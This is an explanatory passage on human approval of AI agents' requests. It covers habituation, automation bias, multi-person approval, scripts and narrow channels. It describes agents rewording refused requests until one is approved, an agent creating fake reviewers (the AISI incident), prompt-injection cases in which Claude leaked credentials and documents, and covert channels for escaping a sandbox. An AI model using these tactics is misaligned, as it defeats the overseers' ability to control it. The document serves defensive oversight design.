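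Something like the second possibility had happened at Google three years earlier, without any sign that the model intended it. Blake Lemoine, an engineer, was testing a conversational model called LaMDA for discriminatory language. After months of conversations with it, he came to believe it was sentient. His managers looked into the claim and rejected it. Lemoine invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, which he said had asked for one, and took the matter outside the company. Google put him on leave in June 2022 for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him the following month.

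The transcript Lemoine published suggests that LaMDA was probably not following a plan. He told the model he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. It agreed enthusiastically, as a system trained to continue a conversation plausibly would. The transcript can't settle whether LaMDA had any experiences. But Lemoine was persuaded even though he was a professional whose task was to find the model's faults, and LaMDA was far weaker than any model an operator works with now.

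GPT-4o won over many more people. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older model from ChatGPT, and users protested. Some had come to regard GPT-4o as a friend or partner. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o was trying to secure its own future. Ordinary product development offers a simpler explanation, since some people will want to keep a model that was rewarded in training for pleasing them. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and partly blamed the way it had used customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training.

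No model in the AISI test or the simulations got a real company to reverse a decision to switch it off, but GPT-4o's users did so in less than a week. Unlike a boxed AI, they could cancel their subscriptions and complain in public. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not give in to petitions. By then, according to the company, only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, so it had much less to lose by refusing than in August.

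## Why do people approve requests they should refuse?

An operator can approve a dangerous request even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Anthropic tested this in 2026 with 1,053 paid professional testers in coding sessions where an agent kept asking for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The agent had not argued for this command, yet only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it.

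That figure is probably too pessimistic about engineers at work. The testers were in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. They may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do any damage. Anthropic also had a product to promote, since it was comparing the testers with an automated check that it was about to make the default in Claude Code. That check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. But even if engineers on real projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve nearly half.

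### Habituation

The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The likely cause is habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. Someone who has read forty harmless prompts recognises the format of the forty-first and approves it without taking in the words.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), measured habituation over three weeks. Every weekday, students installed and ranked three phone apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording through the microphone at any time, and the students had to pass a quiz on these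 permissions before they started. The 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five permission lists a day on average. They rejected 87 percent of the risky apps at first and 64 percent by the end.

The participants had stopped acting on their belief that some permissions were risky, though nobody had persuaded them that these were safe. In a survey afterwards, they still rated their concern about the risky permissions at about 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with about 2 for the harmless ones.

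Some students may have learned from experience that installing a risky app had no consequences, rather than becoming inattentive. But 47 of them, chosen at random, saw warnings that kept changing in appearance. At the end, they still rejected 76 percent of risky apps, compared with 55 percent in the group whose warnings always looked the same. Risky apps were equally harmless in both groups, so the difference is good evidence that attention mattered. Students were also more likely to reject a risky app after a day or more without warnings.

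Sometimes reading the approval prompt carefully wouldn't help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the command doesn't show what is in the script.

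### Automation bias

Even people who read a request may defer to the machine that made it. Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. It matters for approvals because an agent that asks to take an action is also recommending it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. Half the doctors got the original suggestions, and the other half got a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 percent on average and the second 73.3 percent, a gap of 14 points after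 statistical adjustment. About 70 percent of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The average understates the effect of the flawed advice, because both groups saw sound advice in three of the six cases. If the whole gap came from the other three, it was about 28 points there. The trial shows that many doctors given flawed advice failed to catch serious errors that their training had prepared them to look for. But they were compared with doctors who had good advice, so it doesn't show that they would have done better with no advice.

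Professional experience makes people less likely to accept a wrong suggestion from an AI, but many experienced people still do. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions for reading mammograms, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers dropped from 80 to 20 percent. An engineer whose coding agent has been right all week is in a similar position to a radiologist after the first ten mammograms, although the engineer's trust may rest on hundreds of good suggestions.

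Reducing the number of prompts might get people to read them again, but it won't make anyone doubt an agent that is usually right.

### What approval rates show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. By August its figure was 97 percent, and it did not explain the difference. These rates cover only the prompts that people still see. Anthropic found that experienced users let Claude run with full automatic approval about twice as often as new users. By the summer, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

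An approval rate, even one as high as 97 percent, can't by itself show that a reviewer is careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses only those five and approves 99.5 percent. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100 percent, just half a percentage point higher. A third reviewer, who refuses 30 harmless requests and approves all five harmful ones, has a rate of 97 percent.

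Anthropic suspects that many users approve requests by reflex, and points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows that they refuse some of what they read. But a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so we would expect users to reject plans more often than other requests even if they weren't approving those by reflex. The experiment with the planted command is much better evidence, because the researchers knew which request the testers should have refused.

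A rise in approvals over time is also hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. They approved 30.1 percent of these submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 percent in the second, while approval of human-written code in the same projects declined. They also wrote 22 percent fewer comments per review by the end. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern better than justified trust. But reviewers might also approve more and comment less if the agents' code had improved, which the study did not measure directly.

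*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61 percent even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Careful code review is a poor substitute for checking actions, because an agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code.

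Developers who knew about the danger reported being less careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general. They may understate the problem, because people often don't notice when their oversight lapses, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in interviews with 12 people about their everyday use of AI.

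### How repetition adds up

A reviewer who is almost always right can still fail if they face enough harmful requests. If a reviewer approves a harmful request with probability p, the chance of approving at least one in n such requests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The same formula applies to repeated attempts to escape a sandbox.

With p = 0.001, or one error in a thousand, that chance is about 9.5 percent for 100 harmful requests and 99.3 percent for 5,000. At the error rate of Anthropic's testers, it would reach 98 percent after two. Harmless requests don't count towards n, so an ordinary agent might take years to reach 5,000, but one that keeps trying to get a particular permission could reach 100 in an afternoon.

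The formula assumes that p stays the same and that the answer to one request doesn't affect the next. But an engineer who remembers refusing a request will probably refuse an identical one. If the engineer always repeats the first refusal, the chance of a wrongful grant stays at 0.1 percent however often the agent asks. If each refusal halves the chance of an error on the next request, the total chance stays below 0.2 percent.

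An agent can raise the chance of approval by rewording a refused request, either leaving out whatever the engineer objected to or giving a different reason. Suppose the chance of approval starts at 0.1 percent and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every request. The hundredth request has only a 10 percent chance, but the chance that the engineer has approved at least one of the hundred is about 99.5 percent. An agent doesn't have to be hostile to do this. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), agents are designed to look for another path after a person denies them permission. The other path is usually harmless, but an engineer who sees each version separately may not realise that it is the same request.

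Some data on repeated attempts exists, although it concerns attackers trying to mislead a model rather than a person. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one benchmark succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt, and about 5 to 6 percent of the time within 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures. For 100 independent attempts at 0.1 percent each, the formula gives 9.5 percent. The gap may be due only to rounding, because a true rate of 0.055 percent would also round to 0.1 and would give 5.4 percent. Either way, a defence that stops almost every single attempt can still fail fairly often against a persistent attacker.

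An operator can limit how many times an agent tries by counting refusals and stopping the agent when the count reaches a limit, as Claude Code's automated check does. Showing the reviewer all earlier refusals next to each new request would also make a reworded version of a refused request easier to recognise.

### Fewer requests, and fixed rules for the safe ones

If reviewers' attention can run out, an operator should ask them only about the few requests that could do serious harm. The operator should eliminate unnecessary requests and approve low-risk actions by a fixed rule.

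Technical limits can remove most of the requests. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that lets the agent write files inside the user's project but blocks the network by default, permission prompts fell by 84 percent. Fixed rules can handle many of the others. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the agent can read and search files without review because these actions change nothing. It can also edit files within the project, where a version history lets the user inspect the edits later.

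Some refusals should be automatic. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's defences by tricking an employee into giving Claude Code a set of ordinary-looking instructions, including one to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. The employee had noticed nothing wrong, and Claude had no reason to distrust its user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on what Claude could read and where it could send data would have stopped this.

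Showing fewer prompts is not enough, because Anthropic's testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The requests that still reach a person should look different from routine ones and explain what the action would affect. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action. Weak evidence suggests that concrete information helps. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected an agent's exact code changes were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without close review, but careful people may simply be more likely to do both.

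Operators should base approval rules on what an action could do, not on what people have approved before. An engineer who clicks "allow" fifty times may be doing so only because they are tired, so those approvals are a poor reason for a tool to stop asking.

A fixed rule can still let a harmful action through, with nobody there to notice. This happened with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Its rules allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to function. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could get Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The rule allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list.

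A human reviewer would probably have made the same mistake, since a request to contact Anthropic's servers looks routine. But people can test a rule in advance and, when they find a gap, close it for every user at once. Anthropic closed this gap by also checking that each request belonged to the user's own session. A tired reviewer can't be fixed this way and may catch a bad request one day but miss it another.

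But a faulty rule fails every time until somebody finds the gap, which can make it worse than a reviewer who fails occasionally. Operators should use automatic approval only where they could accept the worst result, and keep a log to help find the failures. Only 20 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions. Operators also have to consider permissions in combination, as at the food wholesaler, because Cowork needed both the user's files and the connection to Anthropic to let the documents out.

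## Does requiring several people to approve help?

An operator that uses fixed rules for safe requests still needs people to decide on dangerous ones, and they will sometimes decide wrongly. Multi-person approval requires two or more authorised people to consent separately to an action, so a model that persuades only one of them cannot get it approved. The AI-box games ruled this out by making the gatekeeper decide alone, but almost any organisation could adopt it.

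A second approver helps, but usually much less than if the two approvers' mistakes were independent, because people in the same organisation tend to make the same mistakes.

### Where organisations already use it

The best-known example of requiring more than one person is the two-man rule for nuclear weapons, which ensures that nobody is alone where one insider could cause a catastrophe. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes the rule as routine and adds that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-man rule. Banks often have one employee enter a large payment and another release it, and many software teams don't accept a code change until someone other than its author approves it.

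According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (May 2025), the company required two-party authorisation for access to model weights, as one of more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at non-state attackers. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, quotes the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which at this level of security covered "basic insider risk" but not sophisticated insiders or those compromised by a state. An honest employee persuaded by a model doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

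All these rules mainly protect against one dishonest or careless person. If a guard is secretly working for a thief, their colleague probably isn't. A persuasive model is a harder problem because it can make the same argument to both approvers. An AI company therefore couldn't judge how well the rule will work from its record in nuclear security, even if that record were excellent.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act will soon require at least two people to check a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that matches faces on camera footage to a database, before an organisation acts on it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must separately verify and confirm the match. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. Police and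 border agencies are obvious users of such systems, so the exemption could matter a great deal.

The requirement will not apply to biometric identification until 2 December 2027, because amendments the European Union published in July 2026 delayed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14, which requires separate verification but not separate evidence. Two officers could therefore look at the same pair of photographs, see the same match score and make the same mistake.

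### How much a second approver adds

Suppose each approver has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous request. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that two approvers both wrongly approve it is 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1). A third approver would cut this to 0.1 percent.

Real approvers are seldom so independent. They may rely on the same summary, written by the model that wants the access. They may have the same manager, who wants the project finished, or face the same deadline. Suppose that in 30 percent of cases a shared cause like this makes all the approvers fail together or hold together, and that in the other 70 percent they decide independently. Each person's own error rate is still 10 percent. The chance that two both wrongly approve is now

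0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.03 + 0.007 = 0.037,

or 3.7 percent. With a third approver it is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1³ = 0.0307, or about 3.1 percent.

In general, if each of n approvers errs with probability p and a shared cause decides a fraction c of cases, the chance that all of them err is cp + (1 − c)pⁿ. Extra approvers shrink only the second term. The first term is 3 percent in this example, so the total can't fall below 3 percent however many approvers there are.

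| Approvers | No shared cause | Shared cause in 10% of cases | Shared cause in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

Reducing the shared cause from 30 to 20 percent of cases would bring the figure for two approvers down to 2.8 percent, which is lower than the figure for a hundred approvers at 30 percent. So an operator who can afford a third approver may do better to spend the money making the first two more independent. The formula treats c as fixed, but a model trying to get approval could raise it by giving both approvers the same misleading evidence.

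Adding approvers does not prevent an error if they all share the misunderstanding behind it. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them about $900 million. Three people had to approve the transfer, and all three did because they misunderstood which boxes in the payment software would keep the rest of the money inside the bank.

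### What hospitals have found

Hospitals have studied this question more than most organisations, because many of them require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Johanna Westbrook, an Australian health researcher who has led several of the studies, now wants hospitals to stop requiring this. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes one study in which observers watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital give more than 5,100 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check, in which neither nurse tells the other what to expect, for almost 70 percent of the doses.

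Nurses did this for only 1 percent of the doses that required it. For about 93 percent, they shared details while checking, such as the name of the drug, which makes it easy for the second nurse to see what the first one saw. Errors were about as common with a double-check as without one, at 72 and 71 per 100 doses. (The researchers counted even minor departures from the prescription or the rules, but not doses given at the wrong time.) Where a second check was optional, doses that got one had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for those that didn't. Perhaps nurses who ask for a second check have a real doubt, although they may also have differed in other ways.

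Too few of these checks were independent for the study to show whether independent checking works. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 82 nurses, who worked through simulated medication rounds containing planted errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3 percent of the errors, and independent pairs caught 77.7 percent. If each nurse in a pair had missed 33.7 percent of errors independently of the other, both would have missed 0.337² = 11.4 percent, so the pair would have caught about 89 percent. The second nurse therefore added only about half the improvement expected if the nurses' misses were independent. In the formula above, this corresponds to a shared cause in about half of cases.

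Part of the shortfall came from social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26 percent more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. The second check brought them no significant benefit, but among experienced nurses it raised detection from 63.2 to 82.5 percent. This is mildly encouraging for an operator whose approvers are senior engineers.

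Other studies give little support to double-checking as hospitals usually practise it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that it reduces errors. Westbrook also cites a US children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double-checks for high-risk medicines and saw no increase in reported errors over 40 months, but staff can't report an error that nobody notices. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient safety organisation, agrees that good studies are scarce but still recommends independent double-checks for selected cases (*Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*).

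These results may overstate how well double approval would work against a persuasive model, since nobody was trying to get the wrong medicine past the nurses. But nurses check medicines all day on a busy ward, whereas an operator could require double approval for only a few requests a month and give each approver an hour to investigate. A second check might then help more than it does in a hospital.

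### Can more people make things worse?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned that adding guards could increase the risks it was supposed to reduce.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* sets out Sagan's three reasons why adding safeguards can make a system less safe. First, an extra component can introduce a fault that disables the whole system. An aircraft with four engines is less likely to lose all of them than one with two, but more likely to have an engine fire that destroys it. Similarly, each extra guard might be working for the attackers. Second, guards may make less effort because they expect their colleagues to do the job. Third, an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks.

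An extra approver creates a new way to fail under some approval rules but not others. If everyone must consent, one compromised approver can't release anything alone. But if any one of five people can approve a request, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Companies can easily create this arrangement by giving approval rights to everyone on an on-call list.

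A rule that sounds stricter can have the same flaw. Suppose a company requires approval from any two of ten managers, lets an agent ask all ten, and each manager independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving. The chance that at least two wrongly approve is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 26 percent. The company would be safer leaving the decision to one named manager, with only a 10 percent chance of wrongful approval.

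Two approvers may also put in less effort because they rely on each other, which can cancel out the benefit of having a second one. With a shared cause in 30 percent of cases, they do no better than one careful person if this reliance raises their individual error rates from 10 to 22 percent. A rise that large is possible, but Bunn's reply to Sagan is a reason not to assume it. Sagan assumed that each added guard made every guard 15 percentage points less effective, so a force of six was useless. Bunn showed that if each new guard made the others only 5 percent less effective, the force would quickly approach full effectiveness and stay there. There was no public data to show which assumption was right.

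Ghaffarzadegan later simulated a guard force and found that shared faults could make a larger force less secure, and that reduced effort made this worse. Overconfidence alone did not reduce security. But he built the simulation from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows that the argument is coherent but doesn't show that real guards behave this way.

Bunn suggested measuring the effect with mock attacks, and an operator could do something similar by occasionally sending its approvers a harmless request that looks dangerous. If individuals approve 10 percent of these requests and both members of a pair approve 3.7 percent, the formula gives a shared cause in 30 percent of cases. An operator would need hundreds of test requests for a reliable estimate, but even a few cases in which both approvers made the same mistake for the same reason would be informative.

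### The pressure to agree

Approvers who have examined a request carefully may still give way to each other when they meet. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch put a student in a room with six to eight others who were secretly following his instructions, and asked them all to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. Asch (1955) reports in *Opinions and Social Pressure* that people ordinarily make mistakes on this task less than 1 percent of the time. When everyone else gave the same wrong answer, the 123 students he tested agreed with it in 36.8 percent of their choices.

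Students with one ally who answered truthfully made about a quarter as many of these errors. Errors still fell to 9 percent when Asch had the dissenter give an even worse answer than the majority, so breaking the unanimity helped by itself. But when an ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, the student from that point gave in about as often as students who had never had an ally.

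*Rethinking conformity and imitation* points out that Asch's participants contradicted a unanimous majority about two-thirds of the time, so the common claim that these results prove groups crush independent judgement is an exaggeration. But a safeguard that fails a third of the time when the right answer is in plain view is a poor one. The answer to a question about network security is less obvious, which gives a sensible person more reason to think that the others know something they don't.

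In Asch's experiments, a single opponent led students into error 3.6 percent of the time, two opponents 13.6 percent and three 31.8 percent. Adding more opponents made little further difference. So a company that goes from two approvers to four and asks them to speak in turn may put much more pressure on whoever speaks last. The students in Asch's groups had no authority over each other, but in a company even one opponent can be hard to contradict if that person is your manager.

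### Making two approvals count as two

The formula for shared causes and Asch's results both suggest that a company should put more effort into keeping approvers independent than into adding more.

Approvers need separate evidence. If both read only the model's summary, they may catch a bad argument but not a false statement of fact. Even before anyone writes a summary, a model can influence which tests people run, as Anthropic's study of 50 analysts found. At least one approver should therefore get the facts from a source the model doesn't control, for example by looking at the network settings directly. Both approvers also have to judge whether the action is safe, because if one checks only the network and the other checks only whether the project needs the access, each question gets a single check.

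Each approver should also record a decision, with reasons, before learning what the other thinks. They can still talk afterwards, and often should, since one may have noticed something the other missed. But a refusal should become an approval only if the discussion produces new evidence that both can check. Otherwise the more confident approver may end up deciding for both.

The operator has to know that the approvals come from two different, authorised people. An agent that can create accounts can also create fake reviewers, as one did in the AISI incident to put pressure on a maintainer, so an approval by email or chat is weak evidence that a person sent it. Requiring each approver to log in with a physical security key would be much better, provided the agent can't use either person's computer once they have logged in.

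Finally, one refusal must be enough to stop the request. This prevents anyone from asking ten managers until two approve, but only if the refusal still applies when the request is made again. Neither the agent nor the engineer who wants the work done should choose the approvers, and a reworded request should go back to the people who refused the original.

The right to refuse does little good if approvers are afraid to use it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a medicine that a senior colleague has prepared. Similarly, if a company pairs a junior engineer with their own manager, the engineer's approval may add little to the manager's. Choosing approvers from different teams, with different managers and deadlines, would reduce this pressure and remove several likely shared causes of error.

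### Delays and wrongly refused requests

A rule that makes dangerous requests easier to stop also makes safe ones easier to stop. Suppose each approver wrongly refuses 5 percent of safe requests, and a shared cause again makes both approvers decide the same way in 30 percent of cases. Together they will block about 8.3 percent of safe requests (1 − (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.95²)).

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. On average, a single approver would let through one of them and wrongly refuse about 50 safe requests, while two approvers would let through 0.37 and wrongly refuse about 82. Adding the second approver therefore causes about 52 extra wrong refusals for every dangerous approval it prevents. That is well worth it if the dangerous request would let a model's weights leave the company, since people who need a safe transfer can explain why and apply again. It is far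 too many wrong refusals for requests to install a common software package.

Requiring several approvers also takes up more of people's time. Independent checks in the simulation took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. According to an information sheet for an NHS study on the trial registry ISRCTN (2026), double-checking costs between £412 million and £1.28 billion a year, and the delays can harm patients. Westbrook gives the example of patients waiting longer for pain relief or antibiotics while a nurse looks for a colleague.

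Delays also tempt people to avoid the rule. In the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, nurses skipped double-checks when they were busy, when they thought the risk was low or when no second nurse was available. An engineer who can't find a second approver at eleven at night may ask for a standing permission the next morning to avoid another delay, and the agent would then have permanent access.

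A company can avoid much of this by requiring two approvals only for actions that could cause severe or permanent harm, and by having enough approvers on duty to handle them promptly. Approvers also make better decisions when they get fewer requests, since two people who each see fifty a day will probably both stop reading them.

The rule should apply only to giving a model more access. Any one authorised person should be able to pause a model or take its access away. If two people had to agree to pause an agent, the agent could keep running by persuading just one of them.

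## Do scripted responses and limited channels help?

Adding approvers does not control what the model writes to them or how they answer, but an organisation can control these too. It can script the operator's replies, set in advance what the operator may grant, restrict what the model can send, or give the decision to somebody who never talks to the model. These measures are easy to confuse, but each stops a different kind of persuasion, and adopting only one may leave an easy way round it.

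| Measure | What it controls | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | What the operator says | Improvised promises and long debates | The operator still reads every argument and may act on it |
| Decision rule | What the operator may grant | Exceptions for a good argument | False information that makes a request seem to meet the rule |
| Limited channel | What the model can send | Long arguments and emotional appeals | A wrong answer that people trust |
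| Separation of roles | Who decides | Direct persuasion of the decider | Persuasion of the person who briefs the decider |

The AI-box gatekeeper who won by acting like a bureaucrat had something close to a script. That gatekeeper never released the AI but still made dangerous concessions, because they had no decision rule for concessions short of release.

### A sample script

Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a sandbox with no network access, and an employee exchanges messages with it. The employee may copy files into the sandbox from a list of approved software sites but has no technical means of opening the network. A colleague who doesn't talk to the agent decides on everything else. The employee's script might look like this:

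| Situation | The employee's reply |
|---|---|
| The agent asks for network access | "Please fill in the request form. I can't approve access in this conversation." |
| The form asks for a file from an approved site | "I'll copy that file into your sandbox. The network stays closed." |
| The form asks for anything else | "I've passed your form on. You'll have an answer by noon tomorrow. Please continue with work that doesn't need it." |
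| The agent writes that the matter is urgent | "I'll report that, and someone will check it with the people affected." |
| The agent writes that a manager has already agreed | "I'll ask that manager myself." |
| The agent makes an argument that the script doesn't cover | "I can't answer that argument, and it may be right. Arguments made here can't change your access. I've recorded it for the next review of our rules." |
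| The agent repeats a refused request | "That request has had its answer. I'm pausing this session." |

The scripted reply to an unforeseen argument matters most, because nobody can list every argument in advance. It lets the employee lose the debate without granting anything. Datawitch had the same permission to ignore a flawless argument in an AI-box game and still gave in, so a script alone is weak protection. It works better here because even a completely convinced employee can't open the network.

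A large school trial suggests that preparing a refusal helps somewhat. *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of Repeated Implementation Intention Formation on Adolescent Smoking Initiation* reports the trial, which randomly assigned 48 schools to one of two programmes. Eight times over four years, pupils in one group made if-then plans for refusing a cigarette and read anti-smoking messages. The other group did the same for finishing homework. Among the 6,155 pupils who had never smoked at the start, 29.3 percent of the first group had tried smoking by the end, compared with 35.8 percent of the second. The effects on regular smoking were less consistent. Some of the benefit may have come from the messages, and a model could probably adapt to a refusal better than a friend offering a cigarette could.

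People also abandon scripts, sometimes under very little pressure. Clorox is suing Cognizant, the contractor that ran its IT help desk, over a cyberattack in August 2023. According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, Clorox had told help-desk workers to verify callers with an identity tool or, if that was unavailable, to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. Clorox alleges that a worker skipped these checks and reset a hacker's passwords, then reset the second login step twice and changed the phone number that received login codes. The hackers used the same tactics to take over the account of an employee in IT security. Clorox puts its losses at $380 million.

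These are Clorox's allegations. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it reasonably performed, and blamed Clorox's own security. But the partial transcripts in the lawsuit contain no sophisticated argument. In one that Carrier Management (2025) quotes, the caller says he can't connect because he has no password, and the worker offers to provide one. Solving such problems is a help-desk worker's job, and it is also part of the job of an engineer who works with an agent. Clorox says it held weekly meetings with Cognizant's managers about the rules, so reminders evidently weren't enough. Software that blocked every reset until the worker had completed the identity check would have made the script much harder to skip.

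### Fixed rules and how people get round them

A decision rule still works after the operator has changed their mind, provided they can't override it. But the rule relies on facts about the request, and whoever wants the request approved may be able to change those facts.

Banks have run into this problem with loans. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied a bank that based its lending decisions on a score calculated from hard information, such as income, with no room for a loan officer's judgement. The officers' pay depended on how much they lent, and they increasingly ran an application through the system several times to get it over the approval cut-off. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), covers almost 250,000 applications and finds that this manipulation was widespread.

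An agent could do much the same. If the rule allows downloads of up to 50 megabytes, the agent could split a 200-megabyte file into four parts, or an engineer with a deadline might do this on its behalf. The operator should therefore keep the first version of every request and compare later versions with it. In a separate study of mortgages, Berg used the officers' first entries in this way to identify applications they had altered to avoid a review.

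A rule can also become outdated. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority included a list of warning signs in its draft guidance on when banks may delay a suspicious payment. Most respondents who commented on the list wanted it changed or removed, partly because it left out important types of fraud and would not keep up with new ones. Others wanted to keep it, to protect legitimate payments from unnecessary delays. The regulator dropped the list from its final version, *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), and left more to the banks' judgement.

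That solution suits banks, which must let nearly all payments through. An operator guarding a sandbox can instead write a list of allowed requests and refuse everything else. Such a list stays useful longer than a list of warning signs, because the operator will probably refuse even a trick that nobody anticipated. The drawback is that the operator will also refuse harmless requests that nobody anticipated.

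### How much can a limited channel carry?

Engineers can measure how narrow a channel is in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and a choice among *n* fixed answers carries at most log₂ *n* bits. If a model can reply only "yes", "no", "unsure" or "unclear question", each reply carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A page of English has about 3,000 characters and carries about 3,000 bits, based on a common estimate of roughly one bit per character that allows for how predictable English is. People can work out in advance what might follow from each of four replies, but not from every possible page.

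The operator also has to limit the number of replies. A random 12-character password drawn from the 94 printable characters on a keyboard contains about 79 bits, so a model could pass such a password to an accomplice in 40 replies of 2 bits each. If the model can choose when to reply, the timing can carry information too, much as a program in Lampson's note could signal by varying its load on the machine. Software can prevent this by releasing every reply at a fixed time.

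A narrow channel doesn't limit the damage a reply can do. If an engineer asks a model whether it can safely be connected to the internet, and has decided to follow the answer, a one-bit reply is enough to release it. The channel stops the model from arguing for its answer, but the answer may still be false. Operators should therefore use such channels for questions where they can check the answer or could survive a wrong one.

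The request form in the sample script is a practical compromise. If the agent must choose one of 50 sites, one of four durations and one of eight reasons, it can submit only 1,600 possible forms, or just under 11 bits. That leaves no room for flattery or a sad story, but also none to explain an unusual need. Adding a comment box would allow explanations, but it would also let the agent try to persuade the operator. Looser limits may still be useful, since the model lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed.

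### Oracles that gain nothing by manipulating people

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two designs for question-answering systems, or Oracles, that should be safe even under very pessimistic assumptions. The paper assumes that the Oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one message it could write would get it out. A gatekeeper's willpower would not stop it under these assumptions, so the designers have to prevent the Oracle from sending any such message or remove the reward for sending it.

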